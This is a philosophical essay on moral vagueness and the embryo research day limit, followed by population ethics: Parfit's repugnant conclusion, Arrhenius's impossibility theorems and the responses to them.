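Timothy Williamson thinks that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can discover. If day 23 were the last day on which research is permissible, somebody who guessed it would be right only by luck, because he would have made the same guess if the boundary had been at day 22. On this account the committee could have made a serious mistake. If the boundary is at day 9, researchers have been wronging embryos ever since, and if it is at day 60, they have needlessly given up useful knowledge. Nobody can work out the boundary from agreement about newborns and unfertilised eggs, but that is no reason to doubt the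 agreement, just as a person can be sure that a stadium holds more than a hundred people without knowing the exact number.

Williamson holds that the boundary of a word depends on how people use it, in ways too complicated to trace. This is easier to accept for "heap" than for "wrong", since it would be strange if a slight change in how people speak could change whether an experiment is wrong. A moral realist who says that something other than usage fixes the boundary must accept that experiments become wrong on one particular day of an embryo's development, for no reason that anyone can understand.

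On the second account, morality itself leaves some questions open, so the question about day 40 has no answer. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2016 that moral realists should prefer this view, because if "wrong" refers to the same real property however people speak, its vagueness cannot come from their speech. This account greatly weakens the objection that agreement on clear cases cannot settle hard ones, since nothing could settle these hard cases. But a researcher must still decide whether to do the experiment, and the lack of an answer does not make it permissible. It is also unclear which day is the first without an answer.

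The third account, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, traces vagueness to language. People have never given "wrong" one exact meaning, and many exact meanings would fit everything they have settled about its use. One might put the boundary at day 10, another at day 14 and another at day 30. Fine counts a sentence as true if it is true on all these meanings, and false if it is false on all of them. "It is wrong to kill a newborn for research" is true on all of them. "It is wrong to destroy an embryo on day 20" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "There is a last day on which research is permissible" is true because every exact meaning has such a day, though the day differs. This explains how the second premise of the sorites argument can be false even though nobody can point to the day that makes it false.

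If the ordinary meaning of a word doesn't settle whether it applies to a case, lawmakers can decide for legal purposes, as they do when they set the age of adulthood at 18. Warnock's remarks about counting fit this account best, but the account is easy to abuse. A Jamaican planter might have said that nobody had settled whether "person" covered Africans, when only people like him had any doubt. The bishops would deny that there is any doubt about whether an embryo is a human being. Someone has to argue on moral grounds that a question is open before lawmakers may settle it.

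### Whether a complete theory would find the day

A complete theory of the good would have to determine whether each experiment was permissible on each day of development, but theories contain vague terms too. Harris holds that the beings who matter most are persons, and that a person is a being able to value its own existence. No embryo can do that, so on his view it hardly matters whether the limit is 14 days or 30. But a newborn can't do it either, so anyone who holds this view needs another reason for thinking it wrong to kill newborns, such as their parents' grief. His answer to the hard case of embryos therefore makes a clear case, the wrongness of killing newborns, less secure.

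A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain can also answer, because an embryo has no working brain at 30 days and cannot feel anything, so research at that age does it no harm. "Able to feel" becomes vague only much later in pregnancy. A theory with vague terms can therefore settle cases far from its own borderline, which gives it an advantage over common-sense morality for anyone who accepts it. The bishops would see the verdict as a reason to reject the theory.

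A theory can also become more precise without becoming more credible. The rabbis' idea of rising value can be written as a formula in which an embryo's value on day *d* is *d* divided by (266 − *d*), which is zero at conception and grows without limit as birth approaches. If the benefit of an experiment is worth 0.1 on the same scale, the last permissible day is day 24. Squaring the formula preserves both properties but moves the last permissible day to day 63. Nothing in the rabbis' view favours one formula over the other. The rabbis supported the 14-day limit and, when critics called it arbitrary, replied that "arbitrary limits are sometimes appropriate".

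### A fair procedure instead of a verdict

People who cannot agree on a verdict may still agree on a fair way to make a rule. Rawls distinguished procedures that aim at an independent right answer, such as a criminal trial, from procedures that do not, such as a fair lottery. Even a fair jury can convict an innocent man. In a fair lottery, nobody deserved the prize beforehand, and whoever wins it is entitled to it. If there is a hidden right answer about embryos, the Warnock committee was like a jury and may have reached the wrong verdict. If there is no right answer, or the meaning of our words does not settle the question, choosing among the borderline days is more like holding a lottery, and the choice mainly needs to be fair and the rule workable.

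The British procedure had several strengths. The committee asked for evidence from many sides and published its members' dissents. The government then invited comments on the report, and members of Parliament voted without instructions from their parties. The law allows people with a conscientious objection to refuse to take part in the research. Warnock hoped for a policy that was "if not right then at least all right, to the largest number of people". As with the American commissioners, committee members who shared a moral view did not always hold it for the same reasons, as Warnock said in 1986.

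A procedure of this kind can give people good reason to obey a rule, even if they voted against it, because they had a hearing and can try to change it. But it cannot show that the research is morally permissible. The Commons voted against research in 1985 and for it in 1990, though nothing about embryos themselves had changed. Members had learned more about the science by then. If this improved their judgement, the new information, rather than the procedure, is the reason to trust the second vote more than the first.

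A procedure also cannot be neutral about who deserves a hearing. If the bishops are right, the embryos had more at stake than anyone, and the majority decided what happened to them by weighing other people's interests against their lives. Opponents of research spoke for the embryos, but the anti-abortion charity LIFE called the report's treatment of its case "inadequate to the point of dishonesty". The compromise also gave these opponents rather little, because it limited how long researchers could keep an embryo but they would still destroy every embryo they used.

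### From 14 days to 30

For decades the 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. Croft had foreseen the difficulty that would arise when "some clever person" managed it. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, reports that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it.

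In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, relaxed its support for the rule, as PET notes. It removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden research without setting a new limit, and said a special review could consider them where local law allowed and the public broadly supported them. In November 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

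On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics went slightly further and recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce it. The council hopes the research will reduce miscarriages and make IVF more successful. It chose 30 days partly to let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. The legal limit is still 14 days.

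The 1984 committee could point to a change in the embryo at about 14 days. The council's case for 30 days depends much more on what scientists could learn. People who accepted the old limit because they thought an individual begins at 14 days have been given no reason to accept the new one, though those who accepted it as a fair compromise can accept another if the procedure is fair again. The council consulted the public, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people. But Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, objects in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change. She also doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint, since it forbade only what nobody could do. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, accuses the regulator of ignoring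 "overwhelming opposition" to looser safeguards on embryo experiments. Campaigners can organise responses to a consultation, so this is weak evidence of what most people think. Smajdor's criticism is more serious, because a limit that moves soon after it begins to restrict scientists will reassure few of the people it was meant to reassure.

Counting days works even less well for embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells without fertilising an egg. A model has no day of fertilisation to count from, and it may skip early stages. In 2023 several teams made models that resembled embryos up to about two weeks old. Under a voluntary British code introduced in 2024, a committee approves how long each experiment may last. Australian regulators have treated one kind of model as a human embryo in law. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*,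 presents an ethical framework that the biologist Naomi Moris and her colleagues have proposed for this research. For many people the most important feature would be whether a model could develop into a baby. Testing this directly would mean putting a model in a womb, which the British code and the international guidelines both forbid.

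## The repugnant conclusion: clear verdicts that cannot all be kept

British lawmakers had to pick a day from a doubtful stretch of an embryo's development, but they could keep both of their initial verdicts, about the newborn baby and the unfertilised egg. In 1984, Derek Parfit published a problem in *population ethics*, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In this problem, people apparently have to give up one of their initial verdicts.

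### From a thousand people to 65 million

Suppose a number can measure how well a life goes for the person living it. A life at 100 is superb, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life below zero is worse for the person than no life at all. Population A has 1,000 people, each with a life at 100.

In population A+, the same 1,000 people are as well off as before, but another 1,000 people live on a distant island with a well-being level of 40. The two groups never meet, and the islanders are glad to be alive. Parfit called this kind of change *mere addition*. Nobody is worse off than in A, and it is hard to see how adding a thousand decent lives could make the world worse, so A+ seems at least as good as A.

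In population B, the same 2,000 people are all at 75. Compared with A+, the first thousand have each lost 25 and the islanders have each gained 35. The total and the average are both higher, and the inequality is gone, so B seems better than A+.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. This inference assumes that "better than" is *transitive*, like "taller than". If Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is at least as tall as Clara, then Anna is taller than Clara.

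The same two steps now apply to B. The first adds as many people again at 40 per cent of B's level, and the second brings everyone to 75 per cent of B's level. The steps can then be repeated on the resulting population, and so on.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | 2,000 | 100 for half, 40 for half | 140,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 75 | 150,000 |
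| After 4 rounds | 16,000 | 31.6 | 506,000 |
| After 8 rounds | 256,000 | 10.0 | 2.6 million |
| After 16 rounds | 65.5 million | 1.0 | 65.7 million |

By transitivity, these 32 comparisons imply that a population of 65.5 million people with lives barely worth living is better than the original thousand people with superb lives. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Most people who compare the two populations directly think the opposite. Parfit's own version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

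This argument resembles the sorites about embryos, but it does not rely on small steps or vague terms. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) makes it with only two comparisons. In the first world, a million people have a welfare level of 100. In the second, the same million are at 101 and another 99 million people are at 1. In the third, all 100 million are at 3. Everyone in the first world is better off in the second, and the third has more total welfare than the second, shared equally.

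### How people judge the first step

Philosophers usually assume that mere addition looks harmless. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all, mostly Americans recruited online. One experiment tested this assumption by asking participants to compare 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at level 10, 50 or 90. Participants were assured that the two groups would never meet. They answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller population is much better) to 7 (the larger is much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Those told to follow their first reaction gave average answers of 2.7, 3.1 and 4.2 for additions at levels 10, 50 and 90 respectively. Those told to think hard gave 3.4, 3.9 and 4.5.

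So mere addition is a hard case. Many participants were also inconsistent about it. When the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good for new people to exist if their lives are worth living but less happy than the average, the typical answer was a mild yes. But 27 per cent of those who judged happy populations said yes and still preferred the smaller population in specific comparisons. More strangely, participants who judged unhappy populations tended to prefer 1,000 people at −100 plus 1,000 more at −90 to the first thousand alone, apparently because the additional people raised the average.

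The experiments did not test the second step, which makes everyone equal, or include lives at 1. The closest comparison was between 1,000 people at 100 and a billion at 50, and participants leaned towards the smaller population even after reflection. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would also reject Parfit's conclusion, which is likely. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers expects judgements about adding people to depend heavily on which other populations are available. Someone might accept adding the islanders when the only alternative is that they never exist, but object to A+ when everybody could have been at 75.

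### What it costs to reject mere addition

Someone who trusts only clear cases can reject mere addition, which is not a clear case, and keep the other verdicts. But he still needs some idea of what is wrong with adding the islanders, and the obvious one, that they lower the average, leads to the unacceptable verdict about the people at −90.

The average view can still favor adding many lives barely worth living over adding fewer excellent ones, which is the kind of result Parfit wanted to avoid. Suppose a million people exist, with an average welfare of zero. Adding 1,000 people at 100 would raise the average to 0.10, but adding 200,000 people at 1 would raise it to 0.17. Anyone who cares only about the average must choose the 200,000. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls this result "Repugnant Addition" and shows that several subtler theories designed to avoid Parfit's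 conclusion also imply it.

Another idea is that adding happy people is neither good nor bad. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If this means that A+ is exactly as good as A, Parfit's argument still works. John Broome also pointed out that if adding the islanders at 40 leaves the world exactly as good as it was, and so does adding them at 60, then the two enlarged worlds are equally good. Yet everyone would say that the world with the islanders at 60 is better.

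### Arrhenius's theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that the difficulty does not depend on mere addition. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. A decade later, Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, used conditions that are harder still to refuse. In plain words, and slightly simplified, they are:

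- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Non-extreme priority.** Making one person's life slightly better does not justify reducing a large enough number of other people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
- **Non-elitism.** It is at least as good to bring one person down slightly if this brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
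- **Weak non-sadism.** Some number of sufficiently bad lives is such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living.
- **Weak quality addition.** For some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no transitive ranking of populations can satisfy all five conditions. The proof relies largely on applying a modest condition, non-elitism, many times. Each application involves only one person who loses slightly, but applying it often enough implies that if a thousand people are at welfare level 100 and enough others are at 1, it would be at least as good for everybody to be at 2.

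The last condition replaces Parfit's verdict against the repugnant conclusion and is harder to reject. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, violates it. On that view, 1,000 people at welfare 100 are worse than 1,000 people in agony at −100 together with 200,001 people at 1, because the totals are 100,000 and 100,001. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the *very* repugnant conclusion. Someone who gives suffering extra weight could accept Parfit's conclusion and still reject this one.

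This inconsistency is a worse problem for moral agreement than disagreement is. When people disagree about embryos, they can leave the question open and go on agreeing about newborns. But everybody could accept all five conditions, independently and after careful thought, and still be wrong about at least one of them or about transitivity. More agreement would not show which of the six claims is false, because it would support them all equally. A person's doubts about the six must add up to at least 100 per cent, so someone equally confident of each can be at most 83 per cent sure of any of them.

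It is less certain that people agree on the five conditions the way they agree about the killing of the sleeping stranger. The conditions are general principles covering every possible population, and Caviola and colleagues did not ask anyone about them. Philosophers find them compelling, but a general principle can seem compelling until someone examines its exceptions, as Sidgwick did with "keep your promises."

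Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, corrected an apparent problem in the theorem Arrhenius favours and shortened the proofs. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) offers a ranking of populations that avoids both conclusions and keeps the standard axioms of population economics. If Arrhenius is right, such a ranking must violate another of his conditions or reject one of his background assumptions.

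Critics deny one of those assumptions, that a finite series of slight declines can lead from a wonderful life to a dreadful one. Parfit himself suggested in 1986 that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would make the world worse even if people gained more in total from the change. On this view, no number of lives spent on bland food and background music could make up for the loss. This implies that somewhere in the series, a person who seems to lose very little loses something that no quantity of lesser goods can replace.

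### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks the repugnant conclusion is a true theorem that Parfit discovered but named unfairly. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepts it. Huemer allows that people can reasonably keep an intuition despite an argument against it, since everyone knows that things move, whether or not they can answer Zeno's arguments against motion. He looks for signs that an intuition should be revised: it conflicts with other firm intuitions, more than one independent argument counts against it, a known bias could have produced it, and it has no deeper explanation. He thinks the intuition against the repugnant conclusion has all of these signs.

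Huemer suspects that self-interest biases people's judgments. People comparing the two populations may imagine living in each and prefer a welfare level of 100 to one of 1, but this ignores how many people get to live at all, which is the matter in dispute. He also suspects a bias from the fact that large numbers feel much alike. He tells of a man at an astronomy lecture who is horrified to hear that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then relieved when the lecturer repeats the figure, because he thought she had said five million.

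The experiments give this explanation only partial support. When Caviola and colleagues asked about 4,000 people at happiness level 60 and 6,000 at level 40, only 35 per cent of participants could work out that the first population's total was 240,000. But those who got the sums right preferred the smaller, happier population just as the others did. Reflection led people to give totals more weight, but most still did not judge by totals alone. The series above also ends with fewer people than live in Britain, a number that is large but not unimaginable.

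Distrusting one intuition also doesn't refute the theorem. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion must still decide about the thousand people in agony. Accepting that too is consistent, but it gives up a verdict that many people would use to test whether a moral theory is sane. Like the proposal to ignore the footbridge case, this approach explains away one reaction while relying on others that arose in much the same way.

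### Denying transitivity

Larry Temkin, Stuart Rachels, Warren Quinn and Chrisoula Andreou have each denied that "better than" is always transitive. Temkin's reason fits Parfit's case rather well. The inequality in A+ seems harmless when we compare A+ with A, because it arises only from adding people who harm nobody. But it matters when we compare A+ with B, where the same people would be equal. If different considerations are relevant to different comparisons, the verdicts need not form a single ranking.

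Huemer has two arguments against this. One starts with someone who thinks B is better than A, Z is better than B, and A is better than Z. If she has A, she should be willing to pay a little to exchange it for B, a little more to exchange B for Z, and a little more to get A back. She would then have A again, but less money. Andreou and others answer that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options, so she could refuse the last exchange.

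The other argument uses only comparisons of value, not choices. Suppose there are four unrelated things, each better than the next, with the fourth better than the first. The first and third together are better than the second and fourth together, because the first beats the second and the third beats the fourth. But the second also beats the third, and the fourth beats the first, so each pair is better than the other, which seems absurd. Temkin could reply that the values of separate things may not combine so simply. Even so, a view on which every option is worse than another does not help someone who has to choose among A, B and Z.

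### Leaving some populations unranked

A milder proposal is that A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, as may be true of a great novelist and a great composer. Arrhenius examines such proposals in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, and Parfit was drawn to one. The proposal blocks the original argument because "not worse than" is not transitive. Two composers may each be neither better nor worse than the novelist, even though one composer is slightly better than the other. The proposal also answers Broome's objection to Narveson's slogan, since a world with the islanders at 60 can be better than one with them at 40 even though neither can be ranked against A.

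Huemer built his version to meet this reply. Everyone in his first world is better off in the second, so it is hard to deny that the second is better. A defender can still insist that the second world's 99 million poor lives make the two impossible to rank, but he must then accept that making every existing person better off is not an improvement, merely because there are also other people, who are glad to be alive. The 2011 theorem also does not assume that every two populations can be ranked. Someone who believes that some cannot be ranked must still say which of the five conditions he rejects, though he can reject it in a milder way, by calling a pair unrankable where the condition ranks them.

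### Twenty-nine signatures

In 2021 Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, tried to reduce the influence of Parfit's conclusion on population ethics. In a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, they agreed that a theory of population ethics may be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agreed that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense, and that other features of a theory matter and may prove decisive.

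The signatories did not agree that the conclusion or total utilitarianism is true, and they took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable or on any population policy. Some also rejected reasons that others gave. Some distrusted the intuition against the conclusion. Others thought the impossibility theorems were good arguments for it, or that a theory could imply it and never recommend anything repugnant in practice. Others doubted that "a life barely worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to judge. Like the American commissioners, they agreed on a result without agreeing why, but their result was only that a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate.

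Readers objected to the statement in the online discussion below an announcement of it, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021). One agreed with every claim in the statement but thought it odd to publish, because nobody had surveyed the field and thirty equally prominent people might be willing to sign the opposite. Another found little argument in it and thought it read somewhat like an appeal to authority. A third complained that the signatories did not show what better work would look like. Dean Spears, one of the 29 signatories, answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in fields that advise governments.

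Spears is right that the position is substantive, since philosophers had spent decades rejecting theories for failing this test. But the signatures add little to the arguments, since the signatories chose to endorse a shared text and several had defended the same views in print for years.

Zuber and colleagues also quote a late change of mind by Parfit. In a paper published in 2017, he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because nobody may reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". If he meant this generally, it threatens every use of a clear case against a theory, including *Transplant* against utilitarianism. But the word "merely" leaves room for someone using reflective equilibrium to count an implausible conclusion against an argument, provided he also counts the argument against his sense of what is plausible. He will probably give up his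 judgment about 65 million imaginary people sooner than his judgment about the surgeon.

### Whether the puzzle can wait

Mathematicians faced something similar in 1901, when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the accepted principles about sets. They went on doing arithmetic, as sure as before that seven and five are twelve. A person without a moral theory can likewise remain sure that killing a stranger for his coat is wrong, because Arrhenius's theorem does not concern such cases.

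The contradiction does involve some everyday principles. Dominance, priority and non-elitism all compare populations of equal size, and people rely on ideas like them when they argue about taxes. Only the other two conditions concern adding different numbers of people. Someone can therefore keep the first three and accept that at least one of the last two must be false if transitivity holds, without deciding which. It is reasonable to leave the contradiction unresolved in this way as long as nothing the person does affects how many people will exist.

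In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), proposes a similar restriction on utilitarianism. He regards it as a political philosophy about sharing resources within a community, and "utility" as a device for comparing ways of sharing them, not a quantity in people's heads that can be added up. This deals with the 65 million but does not fully settle the question, because a community's decisions about housing, child benefit and fertility treatment affect who will belong to it.

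The population choices governments face depend mostly on the first step, whether an extra good life makes things better, since no government will ever choose between a thousand superb lives and 65 million poor ones. A health service with a fixed budget, for example, may have to choose between IVF for couples who cannot conceive and hip replacements for people in pain. Hip replacements may rank higher if it counts only the parents' happiness as the benefit of IVF, but IVF will usually rank far higher if it also counts seventy good years for each child. Climate policy raises the same question on a larger scale, since it affects both how many people will live in the next century and how well they will live.

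The stakes are greatest where everyone could die. Suppose a programme would reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and an official could compare it with spending on road safety. If a trillion more people would live later should humanity survive, and their lives count equally, it would save more than a million. An official who leaves these later people out because philosophers have not settled the matter in practice gives their lives no value. Caviola and colleagues' participants, by contrast, judged on average that adding one happy person to a world of ten billion would improve it.
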